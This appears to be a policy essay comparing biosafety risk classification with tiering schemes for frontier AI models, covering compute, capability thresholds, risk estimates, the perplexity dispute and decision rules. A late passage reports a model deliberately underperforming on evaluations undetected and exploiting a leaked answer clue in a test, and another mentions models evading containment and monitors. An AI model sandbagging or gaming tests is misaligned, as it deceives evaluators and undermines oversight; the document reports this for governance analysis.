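Genetic engineering makes classification harder, because an organism may combine sequences from several sources and have no obvious parent. Under the NIH Guidelines, scientists should analyze such an organism at two levels. They first consider the risk groups of the organisms that supplied the sequences, then what the sequences do, such as making a microbe more virulent or transmissible. They should assume at first that each sequence will work as it did in its original host, but they must also consider that the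 combination may be more dangerous than any of its sources.

Influenza viruses carry their genes on eight separate segments, and scientists can combine segments from different viruses. Under NIH's 2026 draft policy, the containment level normally follows the risk group of the virus that supplied most of the segments. But any gene or segment from the 1918 pandemic virus, or from certain other dangerous strains, triggers an enhanced form of BSL-3. Under the majority rule alone, a virus with seven ordinary segments and one from 1918 would be assigned a lower containment level.

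### The WHO's change of approach in 2020

WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) dropped the pairing of risk groups with biosafety levels. A laboratory now first assesses how likely an accident is in a specific piece of work and how bad the consequences would be. Every laboratory meets a set of core requirements. According to WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020), a laboratory adds "heightened control measures" when the agent or the activity carries a relatively high risk that the core requirements alone cannot make acceptable. The most dangerous work requires maximum containment measures, which resemble BSL-4.

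The main reason for the change was the misreading described above. A draft of the new edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* says that risk groups and biosafety levels may be a logical starting point, but that they have led to the misconception that a pathogen's group directly determines the level a laboratory needs. The risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. WHO also wanted precautions to be affordable, since a poor country gains little from an expensive containment laboratory that it can't maintain.

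A good argument for keeping fixed levels is that an inspector can check the doors, airflow and filters of a BSL-3 laboratory against a list, and a new technician can learn the list. Under the WHO's approach, the inspector has to judge whether the laboratory's own risk assessment was sound. That takes more expertise and gives a laboratory that wants to save money more room to argue.

The old levels have been hard to give up. Early in the pandemic, WHO described the precautions for diagnostic work in its new terms but added that BSL-2 remained appropriate until the new edition came out. Its January 2021 guidance, issued after the new edition, still explained the heightened measures as "similar to Biosafety Level 2". Three years later, Rengarajan and Moore, two safety officers at Emory University, were still translating the terms for their colleagues in *World Health Organization SARS-CoV-2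 Guidance*. This shows that people want a shared shorthand, but not that fixed levels prevent more accidents.

The United States has kept biosafety levels and added risk assessment to them. Its rules set a minimum level for some kinds of work, and a local committee can always ask for a higher one. This approach is probably better for AI, at least while few people are qualified to judge a developer's assessment of its own model.

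### Three reclassifications

NIH issued its first rules on recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different sources) in June 1976. Nobody had been harmed, but scientists feared that a gut bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape and cause cancer or an epidemic. NIH set strict precautions because it couldn't rule that out.

Researchers soon found evidence against the worst fears. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that *E. coli* K-12, the weakened strain most laboratories used, was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. To test the fear about cancer, researchers gave mice live K-12 bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, and the mice did not become infected. NIH relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978, two and a half years after issuing them, and exempted most K-12 experiments in the early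 1980s.

The Guidelines still exempt most of this work and recommend only BSL-1 for it. The exemption does not cover genes for toxins that harm vertebrates, DNA from group 3 and 4 agents, or cultures larger than about 10 litres. These exceptions let NIH relax the rules for well-studied cases while keeping control over the rest.

West Nile virus moved from risk group 3 to group 2 for a less scientific reason. Mosquitoes carry the virus, and guidance from Louisiana State University describes most human cases as mild or without symptoms. ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* records that the sixth edition of the main US biosafety manual, published in 2020, recommended BSL-2 for it. NIH proposed the move in August 2023, every comment on the proposal supported it, and the virus left group 3 on 30 September 2024.

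NIH said it made the change to be consistent with the manual. But NIH itself says a group 3 agent can be handled properly at BSL-2, so the two documents didn't contradict each other. NIH changed the virus's classification to match the precautions, which is the same confusion the WHO was trying to end.

Some other lists still put West Nile virus in risk group 3. These include CNPHI's *West Nile virus (WNV)*, a Canadian government page, and the out-of-date NIH entry in the online database of ABSA, an association of biosafety professionals.

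SARS-CoV-2 stayed in its interim group for about four years and seven months. Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) gives 20 December 2024 as the date it moved to group 2. According to NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2*, a working group from several agencies had reviewed new information about the virus, immunity in the population and the available vaccines and treatments. Much of that evidence concerned conditions around the virus rather than the virus itself. Vaccines had been available for four years by then, so a lack of evidence alone doesn't easily explain the delay. An interim classification with no review date can easily stay in place after the emergency that justified it has ended.

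### Changes to US oversight in 2025 and 2026

NIH began reviewing its biosafety rules in September 2025 and published a draft replacement on 19 August 2026. It took comments until 19 October and planned to issue the final policy that autumn (NIH, 2026). The existing Guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a dangerous virus can fall outside them if nobody has modified it. The draft would also cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions.

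NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes risk groups and biosafety levels as "related but not equivalent". It also asks whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly for genetically modified agents, or whether NIH should rely on the manual's biosafety levels. For engineered organisms, the draft adds a third level of analysis, which considers how likely the sequences are to reinforce one another. If the manual gives neither a risk group nor a containment level for a new agent, NIH would have to set the level before work starts.

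Under the draft, risk groups still determine who must approve a reduction in precautions. A table of changes from NIH (2026) shows that a committee currently needs NIH's approval to lower containment for any project. The draft would let a local committee lower it for group 2 agents, but a first request involving group 3 or 4 would still go to NIH. Once NIH had approved a reduction for a particular agent, committees could apply it themselves. This would keep an outside check on the most dangerous agents while reducing the time NIH spends on routine cases.

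A separate federal policy of 28 July 2026 covers experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. It carries out an executive order of May 2025, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The order defines dangerous research by its possible results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, so it can apply to organisms that are not on any list. *Washington Update*, published by FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports that a single independent board will review such research for all federal agencies, and that work NIH had already flagged will stay suspended until the agencies finish their guidance.

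Functional definitions are harder to apply than lists of names because people disagree about what they include. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules. Lists are easy to check but go out of date, and AI models arrive much faster than new pathogens. A scheme for AI models will therefore need functional definitions, which can cover new cases, with worked examples.

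### Separate classifications for hazard and precautions

An AI scheme should classify a model's hazard and the precautions around it separately, with different labels for each. Anthropic moved in this direction when it limited its AI Safety Levels to safeguards. With separate labels, a developer that improves its filters can report better precautions without implying that the model has become less capable. The same model could also need different precautions in different uses, just as HIV requires different precautions in a blood sample than in an industrial vat.

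The hazard class can still set minimum precautions, with outside approval required for anything lower. The comparison with laboratories does not hold for open-weight models, because biosafety levels depend on a building's owner being able to control who enters, and developers cannot control who uses weights they have released. The hazard class for those models therefore has to be right before release.

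## What an AI tier should measure

Regulators and developers can base a model's hazard class on four main measures: the computation used to train it, what it can do in tests, the estimated risk of harm, and harm that has already happened.

| Quantity | What it captures | What it misses | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of a model, before training starts | Better methods, later training, tools added after release | The EU, as a first filter |
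| Capability | What a model could help someone do, or do by itself | How many people would misuse it, and how well safeguards work | OpenAI, Anthropic and most other developers |
| Estimated risk | Likelihood and severity together | Harms that nobody has thought of or can put a number on | The nuclear and aviation industries |
| Observed harm | Real effects, including ones that no test predicted | Everything that hasn't happened yet | The WHO, when it judges a variant's severity |

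Compute is the easiest of these measures to know early, but it is the least relevant to whether anyone gets hurt. A scheme for newly released models can't simply use the most relevant measure, harm, because harm is the last to be known and the scheme has to work mostly with early evidence.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is:

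compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is the EU's threshold. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it can estimate compute without designing a test or guessing how cleverly a user might prompt the model. This makes compute a good way to decide which planned models deserve a closer look.

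Training compute is a much weaker measure of how dangerous models are. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that new laws largely assumed that models would become more capable through bigger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. The training total does not include the computation a model uses to answer.

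Developers have also become more efficient. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single training run, and many took far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run, so it may still cover these models, but by an uncomfortably thin margin. Legislators could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover more models that used a lot of computation to little effect.

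Training compute is a reasonable trigger for testing a model but a poor basis for assigning its tier. The EU's law partly allows for this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

### Capability thresholds

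Most developers define their tiers by capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a domain only if it can identify a plausible route to such harm and measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be impossible with existing tools (those of 2021, for example), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three domains meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds.

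| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
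| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | The model finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
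| AI self-improvement | The model has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model crosses the novel threshold if it can substitute for the scarce experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs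 from leading programmes. The model would let this team manage the whole project, from design to dissemination, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The same model could cross one company's lower threshold and not the other's, although the two thresholds look alike. OpenAI's refers to creating a threat, while Anthropic's also requires deploying it. A model that could coach a student through growing a pathogen but could not help with spreading it would seem to cross OpenAI's threshold and might not cross Anthropic's. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" also leave room for disagreement.

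OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 is sensible. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, it could find a small increase every time and never cross a threshold, even after ten small increases had put a weapon within a novice's reach. Anthropic does something similar for new weapons by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in set reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The level for cyberattacks has a similar form. Both definitions depend on expected harm, so Google DeepMind cannot apply them faithfully using test scores alone. It also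 needs some view of who the actors are and what they would do.

The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published in July 2025 comes closer to measuring risk than OpenAI's thresholds do, because its assessment covers the deployment environment and the source of the threat as well as the model's capability. Two lines separate three zones. A model below the yellow line, which is an early-warning indicator, is in the green zone and suitable for routine deployment. A model between the yellow and red lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

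Capability thresholds have two weaknesses that better tests won't fully fix. First, models have what Caputo and colleagues call jagged profiles. A model may fail at an easy step and excel at a hard one, so a test of a few steps can make it look more or less capable than it is. Second, a domain can have a threshold only if someone knows how to measure it. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that could copy themselves and resist shutdown, as separate research categories because they do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. That is a defensible way to spend a testing budget, but a reader who sees a model rated below High in every tracked domain could easily conclude that someone had found it safe in areas OpenAI does not rate.

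### Tiers based on estimated risk

Caputo and colleagues, in their memo from the Oxford expert meeting, would prefer tiers defined by an "X% chance of Y harm", with Y measured in deaths, dollars or some other unit. Crossing a capability threshold shows that a model has a dangerous ability, but not how much harm to expect from it. With these estimates, a developer could see whether a safeguard makes an attack less likely or less deadly, and a government could compare companies and add up the risk from all of them.

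An estimate of this kind follows the route from a model's abilities to an injury. Here is a simplified version for misuse by terrorists:

expected extra deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per successful attack

Suppose ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 10 × 0.0009 × 10,000 = 90 expected deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be little better. Capability tests help estimate only the increase in the chance of success, and they measure success at tasks, not attacks. If the true number of groups were one or a hundred, the model would add 9 or 900 expected deaths a year, which could easily put it in a different tier.

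The memo accepts this and sets out an order of preference, starting with numbers where developers can use them. Cybersecurity is the best candidate for numerical estimates because it has a long record of attacks, established ways of reporting them and mature methods for managing the risk. Attackers can also exploit weak systems before hardened ones, so small harms will probably come before large ones, and developers can check early estimates against events.

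Where numbers are impossible, the memo recommends tiers based on scenarios. Experts would agree on a representative set of harmful events, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The complete scenario would define the top tier, and partial versions would define the lower ones. Damage to fundamental rights or to public information might always need scenario-based tiers, because it is hard to find a unit for measuring it. Where scenarios don't work either, the memo recommends capability thresholds as a fallback.

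So companies already do what the Oxford scheme treats as a last resort. The scheme's order of preference is right as a goal, but for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic and there are very few past attacks to count, developers will probably have to rely on capability for some years. They could still publish a rough risk estimate, with its range, beside the capability tier. This would at least show the assumptions about attackers that they have to make anyway.

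### Likelihood and severity

A single figure for expected harm can also hide important differences in likelihood and severity. If one model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills 100,000 people, and another carries a 1 in 10 chance of an event that kills 1,000, the expected number of deaths is 100 for both.

| | 1,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 expected deaths | 10,000 expected deaths |
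| 1 in 1,000 | 1 expected death | 100 expected deaths |

A scheme that sorted models by expected deaths would put a model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people in the same tier as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an event that kills 100,000. Many people would put the second model in a higher tier, and they have good reasons. After an event that kills 1,000 people, hospitals can treat the survivors and governments can tighten the rules before the next one. An event that kills 100,000 may overwhelm those institutions. Small chances also accumulate over many releases. If developers released a hundred models, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the larger event, the chance of at least one such event would be 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%.

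The argument against giving extra weight to extreme events is that their probability estimates are the least reliable numbers in the scheme. Nobody can check a 1 in 1,000 estimate against a thousand similar releases, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten either way, the expected deaths could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000.

A grid of likelihood and severity, as Caputo and colleagues suggest, handles both points. Each box has its own tier, so a society that fears catastrophes can visibly set a lower likelihood threshold in the severe columns. A formula could do the same by raising the number of deaths to a power greater than one before multiplying by likelihood, but few people would understand from the result what they had agreed to. The bands should be wide, each perhaps ten times the one below, because narrower ones would imply a precision that the estimates don't have.

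The severity axis needs more than one step. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, starts at thousands of deaths and puts everything above that in the same category. The Critical threshold for biology mentions the possibility of millions of deaths, but OpenAI gives no likelihood for it.

### Observed harm

Recorded harm is an attractive measure because it requires no theory about attackers and includes harms that testers never thought to look for. Its weakness is delay, which also affects the WHO's top class.

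Observed outcomes are a much better measure in some domains than in others. Caputo and colleagues describe cyber incidents as "practical evaluations" of the technology, because companies detect and report many of them. For self-improvement, OpenAI uses a superhuman research agent as a leading indicator and a sustained acceleration of progress, which is an observed outcome, as a lagging one. In both domains, observation can correct a tier that tests set too low. However, an absence of incidents should count for little in a domain where the first one could be the worst.

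### How much risk developers say they will accept

Any risk-based scheme needs someone to state how much risk is acceptable. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must set risk acceptance criteria, normally as tiers for each systemic risk. They must define the tiers by capability and may add risk estimates or the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Signatories also need a safety margin for errors and for changes after the assessment.

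The code therefore requires tiers to include capability but makes including risk optional, which fairly reflects the science. It also lets the company set the acceptable level. Caputo and colleagues object in general to companies setting this level, because the public bears the risk.

Few companies have given a number for the risk they will tolerate. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries, and found that the lack of quantitative risk tolerances was among the most widespread gaps. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

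These scores are for written frameworks, and a company with a vague one might still run careful tests. SaferAI also favours quantified risk management, so a developer that doubts anyone can quantify these risks was bound to lose marks. Even so, the gap is real, because a company that says it keeps risks "sufficiently" low gives outsiders no standard to hold it to.

Concordia AI rates the models themselves. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which opened in November 2025, runs public tests on released models from Chinese, American and European developers. In each domain, one set of tests measures dangerous capability and another measures safety, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. A risk index combines the two. An outside body can therefore compare many companies' models on the same tests without their cooperation.

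The index leaves out attackers and the number of people at risk, so it is not an "X% chance of Y harm". Combining the two scores also confuses hazard with precautions again. A very capable model that refuses well could get the same index as a weak model that refuses nothing. That would be badly misleading for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals. The separate scores are more useful than the index for setting a tier.

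### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a fifth quantity. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens, its logarithm is the average surprise per token:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

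Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also call the measure the loss, and a lower loss is better. OpenAI measures it on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). With natural logarithms, that is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.7 would correspond to two.

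Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one simple process, learning to predict or, equivalently, compress a very large body of data. Progress on prediction should therefore give warning of new abilities, including ones nobody has written a test for. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects existing ways of auditing models to work less well at those levels. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none would cross until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a concrete milestone.

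Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, turned this into a broader proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman give no figure for the first limit and do not specify who would check compliance, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

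Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss figures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss measures only pre-training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a much lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5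 first, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also argued that a developer could change its training so that the loss figure looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, with almost no downside. Limiting only pre-training would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

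OpenAI's figures support the first objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes how little the score changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the progress that came from reasoning models in that time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pre-trained models had the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed for the leading closed models, but if it held, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

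Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to the same passage, with a total surprise of 100. If one company's system splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.77. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing log-perplexities directly would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion if everyone used the same test text. That text would also have to stay out of the training data, which is difficult once several companies have it.

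Perplexity still has an advantage over compute as a measure. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is directionally much better because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computation more efficiently. Those gains lower perplexity but do not show up in a count of operations. McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models supports the same point from the other side of the dispute.

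Perplexity has no known connection to any particular danger. Pachocki does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.7. A security team or a health ministry needs to know from a tier what to prepare for, and it can't work that out from learning that a model is better at predicting text. A large drop in perplexity would be a good trigger for extra testing, especially inside a company that compares its own models over time, but the tier should then depend on the finished model. Kaplan's suggestions are closer to what a tier should measure: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

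### One overall tier or one per domain

A single tier for the whole model has the same appeal as a single perplexity score, since most people will remember one level at most. Some precautions also apply to the whole model. Anyone who steals the weights gets every capability, so the most dangerous one should determine how well the developer guards them.

Risks in one domain can also affect risks in another. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might get around the systems that contain and monitor it, which would weaken the company's control of every other risk. If the domains are rated separately, all three ratings could look tolerable even when the combined risk is not.

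But the case for a separate tier for each domain is stronger. A hospital network needs to know if a model can automate cyberattacks, but it can do little about a model that helps design toxins. If both models were labeled "High", neither the hospital network nor a biosecurity agency would know whether to act. The domains also need different safeguards, since a filter for questions about viruses would not stop a model from speeding up AI research. Averaging scores across domains would be dangerous because modest scores elsewhere could offset an extreme biological capability.

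Each domain should probably have its own tier, with the highest used as the headline and its domain always named, as in "High for cybersecurity". Assessors could raise the headline where capabilities combine to create greater risk, if they explained why.

Using the highest tier from any domain as the headline makes false alarms more likely as the number of domains grows. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model would have a 14% chance of a false headline with three domains and a 26% chance with six. A few domains, each with a plausible route to severe harm, would be better than a long list of everything that might go wrong.

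### How many tiers the evidence can support

Measurement error limits the number of meaningful tiers. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If two models score a couple of points apart, the lower-scoring one could well be more capable.

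That interval is about seven points wide. On Anthropic's internal measure, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released less than a year earlier. If the internal measure has a similar margin of error, the evidence could separate about three levels within that range. That estimate is for general capability, which has dozens of tests. There are fewer tests of whether a model can help with weapons, and their results are harder to interpret, so they should support fewer distinctions.

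Caputo and colleagues also want a safety buffer below each threshold, so that a model near the threshold counts as having crossed it, and larger buffers for higher tiers. With many tiers, the buffers would take up most of the space between thresholds, and nearly every model would be a borderline case.

Most existing schemes have settled on a small number of levels. OpenAI began in 2023 with four, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and kept only the top two thresholds in 2025. This leaves three possible results in each domain, the same number as the Chinese framework's zones. The volcanologists also chose fewer levels when they went back from a six-by-six matrix to four colours.

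Three tiers per domain seem about right for now. In biology, the lowest tier would cover models that give novices no significant help, the middle tier would cover models that do, and the highest would cover models that can replace rare experts or do the work themselves. The boundaries between these tiers separate different groups of potential attackers, so evaluators can look for a difference in kind instead of arguing over a few points on a test. A finer scale might be justified in cybersecurity, where frequent incidents would show whether the extra tiers matched differences in harm.

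The EU code's requirement for a tier that the model has not yet reached is also worth adopting. When a model enters the highest tier in a domain, the scheme needs a new tier above it. Otherwise, the next model will get the same rating even if it is more dangerous.

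## When the evidence is enough to raise a model's tier

Clear tier definitions don't settle how sure a developer should be before it moves a model into a higher tier. The developer usually has to decide within a few weeks, on conflicting evidence.

### Why the evidence comes late

Anthropic calls its position on biological weapons a "zone of ambiguity". In February 2026, it wrote that its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long trial in a biology laboratory to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

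Quick tests mostly consist of questions with known answers. They are useful while models fail them, because a model that can't answer a virologist's questions is unlikely to guide anyone through an experiment. In early 2025, however, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Once nearly every new model does well on a test, the test is saturated and does little to distinguish between them. Tests of AI research ability have the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains.

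A high score does not show whether a novice could use the model's answers in a laboratory, and the most direct way to find out is to let novices try. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in laboratories.

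Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on other measures: 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the group without AI, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have cut novices' success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

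The trial was too small to narrow that range. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting doubled odds of success. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

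The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026. METR counts four frontier models that appeared while the trial was running. The participants had started with Claude Opus 4, and by February Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Developers typically release a model a few days to a few weeks after finishing it, which is too little time for a trial of this length. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check whether the quick tests are still informative. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range METR gives for leading biology benchmarks, and METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

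An ambiguous trial can still change people's estimates of risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial. Forecasters had expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. METR says the actual result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

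Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this kind of reassurance is dangerous. They argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't get from text, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One case can't show how often amateurs succeed. The trial gives some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on hands-on teaching. But the very low completion rate for the whole sequence counts against their argument.

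Evaluators also have to worry that a model will hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade its monitors, so the result doesn't show that Astra tends to do this on its own. Models can also pick up clues that testers leave by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which some interim versions of Astra used the phrase "single_true" in a variable name to work out how many of five answers were correct. OpenAI has retired that test.

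### The decision rule

A developer that can't wait for certainty can compare the losses from its two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the higher tier is correct. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, which includes unnecessary safeguards, a delayed release and legitimate work that the safeguards block. Let *M* be the loss from a missed alarm, meaning the additional harm expected if a dangerous model is released with the lower tier's precautions instead of the higher tier's.

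Raising the tier is a mistake only if the model belongs in the lower one, and leaving it alone is a mistake only if the model belongs in the higher one:

expected cost of raising = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of not raising = p × M

The developer should raise the tier when the second cost is greater, so when p × M > (1 − p) × F. Rearranging gives:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed alarm is 19 times as bad as a false one, the threshold for raising a model's tier is 1/(19 + 1), or 5%. A developer that thinks there is a 6% chance that its model belongs in the higher tier should move it up, even though the model probably doesn't belong there. So a lack of proof that a model is dangerous is a poor reason to keep it in the lower tier.

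A low threshold for raising a model's tier will produce many false alarms, even when everyone assessing the model does their job well. The WHO accepted this when it set a low threshold for variants of interest, most of which never became variants of concern.

### What a saturated test can show

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model belongs in the higher tier. It runs a quick test on which a "pass" means the model succeeds at a dangerous task. Higher-tier models pass 90% of the time, but the test is partly saturated, so lower-tier models pass 60% of the time. The table shows the expected results for 100 such models.

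| | Belong in the higher tier | Belong in the lower tier | Probability that the higher tier is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 9 | 54 | 9/63 = 14.3% |
| Fail | 1 | 36 | 1/37 = 2.7% |

If the threshold for raising a model's tier is a 5% probability of danger, a model that fails the test can stay in the lower tier. A pass raises the probability only from 10% to 14.3%, and the developer should already have raised the tier at 10%. The test can therefore clear a model but provides little evidence that one is dangerous, much as Anthropic found in biology.

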